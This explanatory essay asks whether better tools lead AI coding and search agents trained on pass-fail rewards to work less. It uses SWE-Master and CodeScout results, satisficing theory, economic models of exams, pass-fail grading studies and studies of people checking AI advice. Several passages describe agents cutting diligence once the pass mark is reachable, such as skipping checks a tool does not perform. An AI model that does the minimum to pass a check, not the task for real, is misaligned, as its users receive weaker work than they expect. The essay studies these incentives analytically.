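# Do better tools make agents trained on pass-fail rewards work less?

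## The question and the concepts behind it

Developers train many language models to work as agents, which call tools and read the results over many steps until they submit a piece of work. Much of this training uses a pass-fail reward, which is the same for any result at or above a set level, the pass mark, and zero for anything below it. The tools keep improving. A better search engine or a stronger helper model can lead an agent to produce better work, or let it reach the pass mark while doing less of the work itself. Experiments can test which of these happens and whether the pass-fail reward contributes to it.

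*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fits the case closely. The agent receives a bug report and a copy of a Python project's code, and it can run shell commands, edit files and submit a patch. In training it earned 1 if the patch passed every test, including those that reproduce the bug and those that check existing behavior, and 0 otherwise. If a run hit its time, step or token limit before the agent submitted anything, it could earn only half. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports, the trained agent fixed 61.4% of the bugs and took 111.2 turns on average.

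The agent had been searching for code by matching text. The researchers then gave it a better search tool, which worked like the navigation in a programmer's editor and could jump straight to a function's definition or list every place that uses it. With this tool, the agent fixed 61.0% of the bugs, about two fewer in 500 than before, and took 91.7 turns, a drop of 17.5%.

Song and colleagues taught the agent to use the tool by training it further on recorded runs of two other models. They attribute part of the saving to that training, so not all of it can be read as the agent using the tool's help to work less. They had also tried the tool on two models that they did not retrain, MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7, and both fixed slightly more bugs in fewer turns (MiniMax fixed 70.4% in 77 turns with the tool, against 68.4% in 82 turns without it).

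A better tool can reduce the work needed for the same result, improve the result for the same work, or let the agent succeed at tasks it used to fail. Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) show in *CodeScout* how these effects combine. They told two coding models which files and functions a bug report concerned, using either a trained search agent's guesses or the true locations from the human fix.

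| Model | Help with locations | Bugs fixed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 13.4% | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | search agent | 17.2% | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | true locations | 19.6% | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | none | 45.2% | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | search agent | 46.0% | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | true locations | 52.0% | 46.7 |

With the search agent's guesses, the larger model did about as well as before with slightly less work. The smaller model, given the true locations, fixed nearly 50% more bugs and worked slightly longer. These are averages over 500 tasks, and a small fall in average work can hide tasks on which the agent did much less and others on which it did more because it finally had useful information. Such a table also doesn't show when the agent produces a sounder patch for the same work, because the solve rate stays the same if the earlier patch also passed.

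An agent can get help through its tools, its retriever or its scaffold. A tool is anything outside the model that it can call, such as a code interpreter, a search engine or another model. A retriever returns documents in answer to an agent's search query. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. Sutawika and colleagues changed the scaffold by putting the locations directly into the prompt.

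### What the reward pays for

*ReSyn* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from automatically checked outcomes as a loop. The training program picks a task, the model attempts it several times, and a checker scores each attempt 1 or 0. The program then adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely and attempts like the failures less likely, and moves on to the next task. Song and colleagues credit each attempt with its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts at the same bug. If two of four attempts pass, each pass gets +2/3 and each failure gets −2/3. If all four pass, each gets 0, so the update doesn't favor a careful pass over a careless one.

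The checker may be a set of unit tests or a symbolic verifier, and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that a bare right-or-wrong verdict is too coarse when an answer meets some requirements and misses others. One remedy is to pay for the fraction of tests passed. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) writes the two rewards side by side. For a task with $M$ tests, where $p_j$ is 1 if test $j$ passes and 0 if it fails,

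$$r_{\text{pass-fail}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_j p_j = M \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{fraction}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j .$$

A patch that passes nine of ten tests gets a reward of 0 under the first rule and 0.9 under the second. Both rules give exactly 1 once all ten tests pass, and neither gives more if the patch also handles a case no test covers. Partial credit for patches that fail some tests therefore does little to improve quality beyond what the tests require.

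A graded reward, as the term is used here, keeps rising as the result gets better. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a CUDA kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, which can always run a little faster. A result's pass margin is how much better it is than it needed to be to pass, on some finer measure of quality. If a kernel had to run in ten milliseconds and runs in seven, its margin is three milliseconds. Measuring the margin of a bug fix requires something outside the reward, such as extra tests or a reviewer's judgment.

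### Effort and diligence

Effort is the work an agent puts in, usually counted in reasoning tokens, tool calls or steps. Diligence is the part of effort that goes into making a result sound by checking it, gathering evidence and justifying steps. Studies often report effort partly because it is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of diligence.

In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) gave three coding models six different sets of tools with roughly the same capabilities. They ran each combination ten times on 65 bug reports, for 11,700 runs in all, and used hidden tests to check the fixes. When agents wrote blocks of Python instead of separate shell commands, they solved about as many tasks with 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens. A single block can search a whole folder, open the matching files and run a check, so an agent can take fewer steps without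 inspecting less. With a tool that took search requests in plain English, agents looked at over 11% more files, some of them irrelevant. Adding a notepad for intermediate reasoning hardly changed the agents' behaviour.

The *SWE-Master* runs contain a more ordinary kind of waste. In one example, an agent with only text search spent four steps scrolling through a file to piece together a single function. It was still looking for information at step 40, ran tests repeatedly between steps 54 and 81 without finding the fault, and failed after 91 steps. An agent with the navigation tool fixed the same bug in 57 steps. The 34 fewer steps don't look like lost diligence. Song and colleagues chose this example to demonstrate the tool, so it is weak evidence about the average run, but it does show that a run can be shorter because the agent wastes fewer steps.

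Long runs raise the opposite problem. Early in the pass-fail training, about a fifth of runs ended at the limit because the agent kept writing and revising its own tests and never submitted. When Song and colleagues later evaluated the patches from those runs, 24.3% already fixed the bug. They attributed the failure to submit to underconfidence, or to the agent's tests being stricter than the task required. The extra testing was wasted effort by the pass-fail standard, though a maintainer responsible for the patched code might consider some of it diligent.

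The same training then made the agent take more turns as its reward rose. In the final evaluation, it ran tests and edited code more often than the version that had only imitated other models. Pass-fail training therefore did not lead this agent to do as little as possible. Song and colleagues suggest that the likely reason is more thorough exploration and self-checking, but we can't tell from turn counts whether the extra turns improved the patches.

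Effort substitution means using help to replace one's own effort instead of adding to it. This is often the purpose of a tool, and replacing work such as scrolling is no loss. It becomes a loss when the agent grows less diligent and drops a check that the tool does not perform.

### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon, who studied how people and firms make decisions, argued that they seldom have the information or computing power to find the best option. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), described an alternative that economists call satisficing, which is a rule for ending a search. The decision maker forms an aspiration about how good an option to look for, examines options as they turn up, and takes the first one that meets it.

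The idea started from a pay-off much like a pass-fail reward. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon supposed that a person values every outcome at either 1 (satisfactory) or 0 (unsatisfactory). Simon had called such pay-offs "flat" in a 1953 draft. His example is a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Simon raised the objection that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, though both are acceptable. He had two answers. Offers may come one at a time, so that the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Or the seller's satisfaction may level off as the price climbs, in which case 1 and 0 are a fair approximation. Once someone with flat pay-offs has found an option that is sure to be satisfactory, further information cannot improve the choice, which is the worry about pass marks in its simplest form.

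However, Simon thought that people tend to raise their standards when good options are easy to find. He also allowed that they could keep the same standards and consider fewer options. A better tool makes good options easier to find, so his theory allows for either response. In pass-fail training, the first response requires a developer to raise the pass mark. Otherwise, an agent with an excellent search tool has to pass the same tests as an agent with a poor one.

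Reinforcement learning has its own line of work on satisficing, much of it on bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards it does not know. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study an agent with the aspiration level written into its choice rule. It values each option by

$$I_i = \rho_i\,(\bar r_i - S),$$

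where $\rho_i$ is the share of past trials spent on option $i$, $\bar r_i$ is that option's average reward so far and $S$ is the aspiration level. While every option falls short of $S$, the rule favours those the agent has rarely tried, and the agent explores. Once some option exceeds $S$, the rule favours the familiar one and the agent settles. If $S$ is out of reach it never settles. Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build a larger agent that aims for near-optimal behaviour on purpose, because the best may cost too much to find. Their illustration is a shopping agent facing thousands of listings.

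A coding agent trained on hidden tests need not be a satisficer, which stops when its patch looks good enough. Training pushes the agent to maximise its chance of passing, although the reward does not rise above the pass mark. The difference matters most when the agent cannot be sure that its patch will pass, because a maximiser still gains from one more check whenever the check raises that chance. When no further check can raise it, the maximiser is indifferent between more work and less unless something else favours one of them. The usual candidate is a penalty on effort, meaning anything in training or deployment that makes a longer or more laborious success worth less than a shorter one. *SWE-Master*, for example, halves the reward when the agent runs into the limits.

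Results on bandits support distinguishing pass-fail rewards from satisficing. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, treat all options above a threshold as equally good and prove that the resulting problems are equivalent to standard maximising ones. A threshold alone does not let the agent stop exploring. It can stop after finitely many tries in the versions that require only a set level of confidence that its choice clears the threshold, but in others it must explore forever. Training could still make a maximiser behave like a satisficer if stopping early is what its successful runs have in common, but that would be a finding about a particular agent and does not follow from the shape of the reward.

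### Two claims that need separate evidence

The suspicion that better tools make agents trained on pass-fail rewards work less combines two claims. The first is that better tools make agents less diligent. Testing this requires comparing the same agent with and without the tool, and measuring how much it checks or gathers evidence rather than counting its steps. The second is that the pass-fail reward causes the drop in diligence. An agent might instead rely on a good tool because it imitates people who do, or because its instructions ask for brevity, and it would then do the same under a graded reward.

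*SWE-Master* compares an agent before and after it gained a new tool, as the first claim requires, but measures turns and tokens rather than diligence. It offers little evidence for the second claim because the agent learned to use the tool by imitation, with no reward at that stage. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports training the same small search agent under three rewards, with everything else held fixed. The reward that paid only for exactly correct answers did worst in every repetition, even at producing exactly correct answers. The other two gave partial credit. This comparison suits a claim about reward form, but it measured accuracy, and an agent can become more accurate without checking its sources more carefully. An experiment would have to vary both the tool and the reward to tie lost diligence to the pass-fail reward.

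## The economics of working to a pass mark

Most of what economists know about pass marks comes from studying exams. A student who only needs to pass faces much the same reward as an agent in pass-fail training. A good teacher or textbook reduces the work needed to pass. Economic models of exams predict when this extra help leads to less effort, provided that effort has some downside for the student. Effort takes up people's time and tires them, but it may have no such downside for a language model.

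### Failing, just passing and passing easily

*A Simple Model of Educational Standards* (Costrell, 1994) considers American high-school students who plan to look for work instead of going to college. Employers check whether an applicant has a diploma but rarely look at grades, so a student gains nothing by learning more than the diploma requires. The sensible options are to do no work and earn a dropout's wage, or to do just enough to graduate. Each student has a highest pass mark they are willing to work for, and if the school sets the mark above that, they stop working altogether.

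Dasgupta and Sethi (2025), in *Educational Standards and Parental Investment*, build on this model and let students value performance for its own sake as well. A student with preparation $\theta$ who makes effort $e$ performs at level $f(\theta, e)$, which rises with both. Passing brings an extra benefit $b$, and effort has a cost $c(e)$ that climbs ever more steeply. The student chooses $e$ to maximise

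$$f(\theta, e) + b\,p - c(e),$$

where $p$ is 1 if performance reaches the pass mark and 0 if it doesn't.

Without a pass mark, each student would settle on some baseline effort. Well-prepared students pass with that effort. Less prepared students work harder than their baseline, but only enough to pass. For the least prepared, passing would take more effort than it is worth, so they put in their baseline effort and fail. Dasgupta and Sethi prove that the groups fall in this order, provided that the extra effort a less prepared student needs to match a better prepared one does not shrink as the target rises.

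In their numerical example, preparation runs from 0 to 1 and the pass mark is 0.8. Students with preparation below about 0.22 fail, and those above about 0.69 exceed the mark. Their formulas give an effort of 0.32 just below the lower threshold, which jumps to 0.98 at the threshold and then falls steadily to 0.23 at the upper one. A little more preparation can therefore triple the effort of a student just below the lower threshold, but it reduces the effort of a student between the two thresholds.

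Dasgupta and Sethi wrote their model about schools and families, but the students' preparation in it can also stand for an agent's help from a tool, since both improve the result of a given effort. The comparison is imperfect because the students' preparation is fixed before they start work, whereas an agent decides how much to use a tool and may need some effort to use it well.

### A worked example

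Suppose performance is help plus effort, $\theta + e$. The pass mark is 10, a pass is worth 20 to the agent, and effort lowers its utility by $e^2/2$. For simplicity, the agent places no value on performance beyond the pass.

An agent with help of 4 needs effort of 6 to pass. That effort has a cost of 18, so passing leaves the agent 2 better off. If a better tool raises its help to 7, it needs effort of only 3, at a cost of 4.5. Performance is 10 in both cases, so the whole benefit of the better tool is saved effort.

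An agent with help of 3 would need effort of 7 to pass. That effort costs 24.5, more than the pass is worth, so the agent makes no effort and performs at 3. With help of 6, it needs effort of 4, which costs 8, so it makes the effort and passes. Its effort has risen from 0 to 4 and its performance from 3 to 10, so performance has risen by more than twice as much as help. The agent starts trying once its help exceeds $10 - \sqrt{40}$, or about 3.7.

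If half of an agent's tasks start with 3 units of help and half with 4, adding 3 units to each task raises its average effort from 3 to 3.5, even though the agent cuts its effort by 50% on half the tasks.

Suppose the agent instead receives a graded reward, such as one based on accuracy, of 5 for each unit of performance. It then maximises $5(\theta + e) - e^2/2$ and chooses effort of 5 however much help it has. Raising help from 4 to 7 lifts performance by the full 3, from 9 to 12.

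When help is 4, the agent works more under the pass-fail reward than under the graded one, and produces a better result. Costrell finds the same pattern among students. If employers could see exactly how much everyone had learned, the most motivated students would work harder, and so would many of those who had given up. But students who had been working reluctantly to reach the pass mark would ease off. Switching to graded rewards therefore won't necessarily increase effort.

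The sharp contrast between the two rewards also depends on the graded reward in this example paying the same for every unit of quality. If each further unit were worth less than the one before, more help would reduce effort under a graded reward too. This happens in Dasgupta and Sethi's numerical example, where baseline effort, which ignores the pass mark, falls from about 0.37 to 0.17 as preparation rises from 0 to 1. An agent that works less with a better tool may therefore be responding only to diminishing returns, not to the pass mark.

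The example also assumes that help adds to effort, but some tools multiply it. A faster test runner lets each minute of checking cover more cases. If performance is $\theta \times e$, effort rises in proportion to help under the graded reward, while an agent working to a mark of 10 needs effort of only $10/\theta$. More help then makes an agent that was already passing work harder under the graded reward and less hard under the pass mark.

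### When the mark or the help can change

So far the pass mark has stayed at 10, but in Costrell's model a school authority chooses it. The authority weighs the extra learning of students who would meet a higher mark against the loss from students who would give up. In this model, if teaching or support at home gets worse by the same amount for everyone, an authority that cares only about total income lowers the mark by the full amount of the decline, and the share of students who graduate stays the same.

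The same algebra, run in reverse, implies that such an authority would raise the mark by as much as help improves. In the worked example, the mark would rise from 10 to 13 when help goes from 4 to 7. The agent's effort would stay at 6, and the result would improve by as much as the tool did.

The amount of help can also depend on the pass mark. In Dasgupta and Sethi's model, parents decide how much to spend on their child's preparation, knowing that the child will work to reach the mark. Some parents spend less than they would without a mark, because the child will work hard enough to pass anyway. In one example, a child does exactly enough to pass for any mark above 0.17 and up to 0.35. By their formulas, the same child would perform at about 0.22 with no mark, so introducing a mark of 0.2 lowers the child's performance even though the child works harder. For an AI agent, the closest counterpart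 to the parent is whoever pays for its tools, who might spend less on search or a helper model once the agent reliably passes without them.

Dasgupta and Sethi cite some evidence that families make this kind of trade. In a study of Romanian schools by Pop-Eleches and Urquiola, children who barely qualified for a better school got less homework help from their parents than children who narrowly missed out. The parents seem to have treated a good school as a substitute for their own effort. No pass mark applied to the parents, so the finding is about outside help replacing effort in general.

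### When the test is noisy

An agent that submits a patch to hidden tests can't be sure what the pass mark is or how its work will score. *Performance in Pass-Fail Assessments* (Bertola, 2024) studies exams with similar uncertainty, in which a student may fail despite good preparation or pass despite poor preparation. Students in the model can reach a certain level of performance without effort, and that level can represent the help an agent gets from its tools.

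Keep the additive example and write $d$ for the pass mark and $b$ for the value of a pass. The agent now passes if $\theta + e$ plus a random error exceeds $d$, where the error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Define

$$z = \frac{\theta + e - d}{\sigma},$$

which is how far above the mark the agent aims, measured in units of noise. Its chance of passing is $\Phi(z)$, the normal cumulative distribution, so it chooses $e$ to maximise $b\,\Phi(z) - e^2/2$. One more unit of effort raises the chance of passing by $\varphi(z)/\sigma$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density, and costs $e$. At the best choice the gain equals the cost:

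$$\frac{b}{\sigma}\,\varphi(z) = e.$$

Suppose that help rises slightly. Both sides of this equation change, and $z$ changes both because of the extra help and because the agent adjusts its effort. Differentiating with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$\frac{b}{\sigma^2}\,\varphi'(z)\left(1 + \frac{de}{d\theta}\right) = \frac{de}{d\theta}.$$

With $k = (b/\sigma^2)\,\varphi'(z)$, this rearranges to

$$\frac{de}{d\theta} = \frac{k}{1-k}.$$

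The normal density slopes down above its centre, so $k$ is negative for an agent that aims above the mark. The result then lies between −1 and 0, so effort falls by less than help rises. For an agent that aims below the mark, the density slopes up and $k$ is positive. At a best choice $k$ must also be less than 1, since otherwise the agent would do better with a little more effort. The result is then positive, so this agent puts in more effort when it gets more help.

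An agent that aims above the mark does so to guard against bad luck. When its tools give it more help, it uses part of the improvement to widen its safety margin and the rest to work less. For an agent far below the mark, a unit of effort adds little to the chance of passing, but it adds more as help brings the agent closer. In both cases, each unit of help changes performance by $1/(1-k)$, which is always positive, so in this model a better tool never makes the result worse.

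The table shows the effort the agent chooses at different levels of help. As before, the pass mark is 10 and a pass is worth 20.

| Help | Exact test | Noise σ = 1 | Noise σ = 4 | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 5 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5 |

With moderate noise ($\sigma = 1$), raising help from 6 to 9 cuts effort from 5.0 to 2.5. Performance rises from about 11.0 to 11.5, and the chance of passing rises from 83% to 94%. With an exact test, effort would fall by the full 3 and performance wouldn't change.

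Noise in the test can also make a better tool increase effort instead of reducing it. Raising help from 4 to 7 halved effort when the test was exact. With moderate noise, the agent with help of 4 makes almost no effort, because its best serious attempt would carry a disutility of 21.9 for a 73% chance of a reward worth 20. Raising its help to 7 increases its effort to 4.1. The agent, tool and reward are the same with either test, so predicting whether a better tool will reduce effort requires knowing how reliable the test is.

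How far effort falls depends on how its cost grows. In a later paper, *Equilibrium Failure Rates in Tests of Endogenous Competence*, Bertola (2025) finds that if every unit of competence has the same cost, students respond to a change in the pass mark by changing their competence just enough to keep the failure rate constant. If each further unit has a higher cost, they offset the change only partly. Raising help works like lowering the mark. This is consistent with the derivation, where a constant cost per unit would mean that $z$ could not change and effort would fall one for one with help.

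### The predicted dip in results

With an exact test, students who work to the mark all land precisely on it. With a noisy test, Bertola says that students who aim above the mark "fear failing" and those who aim below it "hope to pass". Bertola predicts that if the test is still fairly precise, a small difference between students can switch them from one strategy to the other. In the table's case of moderate noise, the switch comes when help reaches about 5.2, and effort jumps from almost nothing to 5.6. No agent aims for a performance between roughly 5.2 and 10.8, however much help it has. In a varied group of students or agents, the number aiming for each level of performance should therefore dip around the mark.

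Bertola looked for this pattern in the results of an economics exam, which had 22 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 12. About 47% of students passed. The scores closely fit a mixture of two bell curves, one centred at 6.8 and covering just under a third of the students, the other centred at 13.2. Bertola reads the lower group as students hoping to pass, and the larger, higher group as students aiming a little more than a point above the pass mark.

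This is weaker support than it may seem. A single bell curve fits worse, but the test of fit doesn't reject it at the usual 5% level (p = 0.082). The two fitted curves also overlap so much that their sum has no dip, just a single peak slightly above the pass mark and a thick lower tail. The dip appears only in what Bertola infers about the students' aims after removing random error from the scores. Two groups of students could also differ for other reasons, such as how well they had learned the subject before the course.

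### What happened when exams became pass-fail

First-semester students at Wellesley College, an American liberal arts college, have taken their courses pass-fail since the fall of 2014. Instructors still recorded letter grades, so Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2024), in *Making the (Letter) Grade*, could measure performance above the pass mark even though it no longer counted. They used a regression discontinuity in time, which compares students just before and just after a policy begins and attributes any sudden change in their results to the policy. This is valid only if nothing else important changed at the same time.

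Letter grades fell by 0.13 grade points, or 23% of a standard deviation. If grades followed a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 41st percentile. Students also moved towards science, technology, engineering and mathematics courses, which award lower grades. That shift could lower average grades without anyone working less, so the fall doesn't directly measure lost effort.

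The college changed the reward but not the help students received. In the worked example, the same change reduces effort from 5 to 3 for an agent with help of 7, and raises it from 5 to 6 for an agent with help of 4. The model predicts a fall in average grades at a college where most students can pass comfortably. The comparison by Butcher and colleagues can therefore show that people perform worse when only passing counts, but not how they would have responded to a better textbook or tutor under either kind of grading.

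In May 2022 the exam board for American osteopathic doctors stopped reporting numerical scores on the first part of its licensing exam and reported only a pass or a fail. Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of COMLEX-USA Level 1 pass/fail score reporting on student stress*, compared the last group of students to receive scores with the next two groups. The average score fell by about a third of a standard deviation and stayed lower. The spread of scores narrowed by a quarter over the two years, and the highest score fell in both years. The pass rate fell from 92.2% to 90.6% and then rose to 93.0%. These results are roughly what one would expect if strong students stopped working for marks they no longer needed.

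Jin and colleagues also asked students in the last group whether the change had affected how they prepared. Three-quarters said no. The 10% who reported preparing less had the highest average scores, and the 16% who reported preparing more had the lowest. This fits the model's distinction between people who can pass easily and people who have to work to pass. But these students had never faced the scored version, so they could only guess how they would have prepared for it. The researchers, who work for the exam board or advise it, had no comparison group that kept numerical scores.

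There is also evidence that a pass mark can help the weakest students. Costrell cites Jonathan Jacobson's study of American states that introduced minimum-competency tests for graduation. Performance improved among the bottom fifth of students but fell among the middle three-fifths. Costrell's model applies to only part of this result, because the declines were concentrated among college-bound students, for whom grades still mattered.

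*Pass/Fail Versus Tiered Grades and Academic Performance in Undergraduate Medical Education* (Modrau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found no lasting loss of academic performance under pass-fail grading. In 2018, Aalborg University in Denmark changed some medical exams from grades to pass-fail and others from pass-fail to grades. Students failed 3.3% of the pass-fail exams and 2.0% of the graded ones. The gap largely disappeared when the researchers counted the lowest passing grade as a fail. They suggest that examiners who could no longer give a bare pass became stricter, which would mean that the switch to pass-fail also raised the pass mark.

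Grades on the final licensing exam didn't change. That is reassuring about students' learning, but it is a weak test of pass-fail grading, because the reform also gave fourth-year students more graded exams when it removed grades for fifth-year students. The licensing exam was still graded, so students had a reason to learn more than their fifth-year exams required.

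## People who check the work of a better AI

The exam studies changed the reward but not the help students had. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua instead offered all the professional recruiters the same kind of pay and randomly varied the quality of their AI advice.

### An experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to read 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so each decision had a known right answer.

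Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 that rose with their accuracy. There was no pass mark. They had an hour, and 44 applications took about 15 minutes at their typical pace, so they weren't short of time.

One group of recruiters had no AI. The other groups had an AI that was right almost always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time, and read in the instructions which one they had. Recruiters practised on 12 applications, the last eight with AI advice, and learned after each whether they had decided correctly. The results below come from the other 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. They combine the average for the group without AI with Dell'Acqua's estimates of how much each AI changed that average.

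| AI advice | Agreed with AI | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | Correct decisions | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2 | 8.1 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% accurate | 53.1% | 30.2 | 8.7 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% accurate | 73.9% | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Over 99% accurate | 84.9% | 18.8 | 8.1 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent over a third less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, and agreed with the advice far more often. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the gap arose because the weaker AI slowed people down. An employer who upgraded from the weaker AI to the better one might therefore see less checking, while one who had used no AI before might see no change.

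The number of clicks, which measured how much of an application a recruiter opened, hardly differed between the groups (p = 0.29 for the two imperfect AIs). Recruiters with the better AI seem to have gathered about as much evidence but spent less time considering it.

The two groups made similarly good decisions, with a gap of one percentage point that is well within chance (p = 0.52). The group with the weaker AI did better on the score out of 10, which also took account of how confident recruiters were (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). Most of this advantage came from the more experienced recruiters.

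In the experiment, recruiters with high-quality AI decided slightly better than those with none, although Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, says they did worse than those with poor AI or none. Collins points out that they would have reached 85% by accepting every recommendation, about ten percentage points more than they managed using their own judgment, which suggests they trusted the AI too little. Collins doubts that the difference in scores would replicate, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to. The instructions described the two AIs in different words as well as different numbers (the company was "very pleased" with one and "pleased" with the other), so the wording may have caused some of the effect.

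We can also estimate roughly from the table how many AI mistakes the recruiters caught, since a correct decision means either accepting good advice or rejecting bad advice. By this estimate, recruiters with the 85% AI rejected about half of its bad recommendations and a fifth of its good ones, while those with the 75% AI rejected about 95% of the bad ones and nearly a third of the good ones. That would be a large difference in diligence, but the published averages may not fit together exactly. It is hard to believe that people who misjudged more than a quarter of applicants on their own could catch almost every mistake.

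### Why rare errors weaken the incentive to check

The recruiters' bonus grew with every correct decision, so greater accuracy always earned them more. But a better AI leaves fewer mistakes to find, so each minute of checking earns less. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) had already studied an employer who must weigh an AI's better choices against the need to keep a human motivated.

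In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, worked out that the more reliable an AI is, the more it costs to pay a person to keep checking it. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online publication, a rational firm might respond by limiting its use of AI, leaving the AI unsupervised and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

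Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, use a simple model that shows where the extra cost comes from. The AI makes an error with probability $p$. A worker who puts in effort $e$ catches an error with probability $q(e)$, and the effort costs the worker $c(e)$. The submitted answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the worker misses it, so it is right with probability $1 - p + p\,q(e)$. If the employer pays $b$ for each correct answer, the worker chooses $e$ to maximise

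$$b\,[1 - p + p\,q(e)] - c(e).$$

A little more effort raises expected pay at the rate $b\,p\,q'(e)$ and costs $c'(e)$. At the worker's best choice the two are equal:

$$b\,p\,q'(e) = c'(e), \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{c'(e)}{p\,q'(e)}.$$

To hold effort at a given level, the employer must raise pay in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate, $p$. If $p$ falls from 10% to 1%, the required pay per correct answer is ten times as high. A worker who checks less carefully at the old pay is judging the task correctly, because careful checking used to fix up to ten answers in a hundred and can now fix at most one.

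Suppose effort runs from 0 to 1, with $q(e) = e$ and $c(e) = e^2/2$. The worker then chooses $e = bp$, up to the maximum of 1.

| AI error rate | Share of errors caught when pay is 5 | Errors in submitted work | Pay needed to catch half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 2.5 |
| 15% | 75% | 3.75% | 3.3 |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 5 |
| 5% | 25% | 3.75% | 10 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.95% | 50 |

As the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 10%, the submitted work gets worse, because the worker cuts back on checking faster than the AI improves. Below 10%, the AI's improvement outweighs the lost checking. Quality dips in a similar way in Dell'Acqua's own model, where a recruiter can either accept the AI's advice or spend a fixed amount of effort to find the right answer for certain. Decisions are perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter always checks, and when it is flawless, but they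 are worse in between.

### A pass mark is not necessary

Marking an answer right or wrong is a kind of pass-fail reward, since no answer can be better than right. People would still have less reason to check a better AI if the reward were graded. Suppose an employer scores a report out of 100 and takes off five points for each false figure. If the AI gets one figure in ten wrong, checking a figure adds up to half a point to the expected score, compared with at most a twentieth of a point if it gets one in a hundred wrong.

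In the earlier worked example, an agent with a graded reward put in the same effort however much help it had, because effort improved the result by a fixed amount. Checking improves the result only where the help has failed, so it is less useful when the help is better. If an agent trained on a pass-fail reward checks less when its tools improve, the pass-fail reward may therefore not be the cause.

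The argument about expense applies less well to AI agents, since a developer doesn't have to pay for a larger reward. But the reward still depends little on whether the agent checks the tool's work. If a tool is right 99 times in 100, agents that rely on it will get the same reward at least 99 times in 100 whether or not they check.

An employer might hope to avoid the problem with a cleverer pay scheme, such as spot checks or a bonus for reaching a target accuracy. Yin and colleagues prove that this cannot work if pay depends only on which answers were correct. Let $w(x)$ be the expected pay of a worker whose answers are right with probability $x$, and assume that the worker cares only about average pay. To sustain effort, the scheme must satisfy

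$$p\,q'(e)\,w'(x) \geq c'(e).$$

The remaining error rate, $1 - x$, equals $p\,(1 - q(e))$, so it shrinks in proportion to $p$. The slope $w'(x)$ must therefore be at least some constant $C$ divided by $1 - x$. Adding up that slope gives

$$w(x) \geq C \log\frac{1}{1-x},$$

which grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. Expected pay must rise at least as fast as $\log(1/p)$. This is much slower than the $1/p$ of a simple payment per correct answer. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the logarithm only doubles.

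Two assumptions limit the result. The proof assumes that one pay scheme must sustain effort at every level of AI accuracy, so it doesn't cover an employer who writes a new scheme for each version of the AI. It also assumes that pay can't be negative. In the worked example with a 1% error rate, a fine of 50 per wrong answer would motivate the worker as much as a payment of 50 per right one. A worker who caught half the errors would lose an average of 0.25 per answer, which a modest wage could cover. The paradox therefore depends on employers being unable to charge large fines for rare mistakes.

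### When less checking does harm

Checking less can be the right response to a better AI. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of still having missed a mistake shrinks exponentially with time. In one example, a mistake takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, but wastes ten hours if nobody catches it. A worker who takes all of this into account should check each draft for about 12 minutes if the AI gets 10% of drafts wrong, and for less than a minute if it gets 1% wrong. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with a mistake, so the better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate. Checking stops being worthwhile only when the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, and from then on any improvement in the AI makes the finished work more accurate.

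In Qi and Wang's model (*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026), workers can spend the effort they save on other projects, so total output rises as the AI improves, provided that workers judge its ability correctly. In Dell'Acqua's model, the saved effort benefits only the recruiter, which is why the employer can end up with worse decisions.

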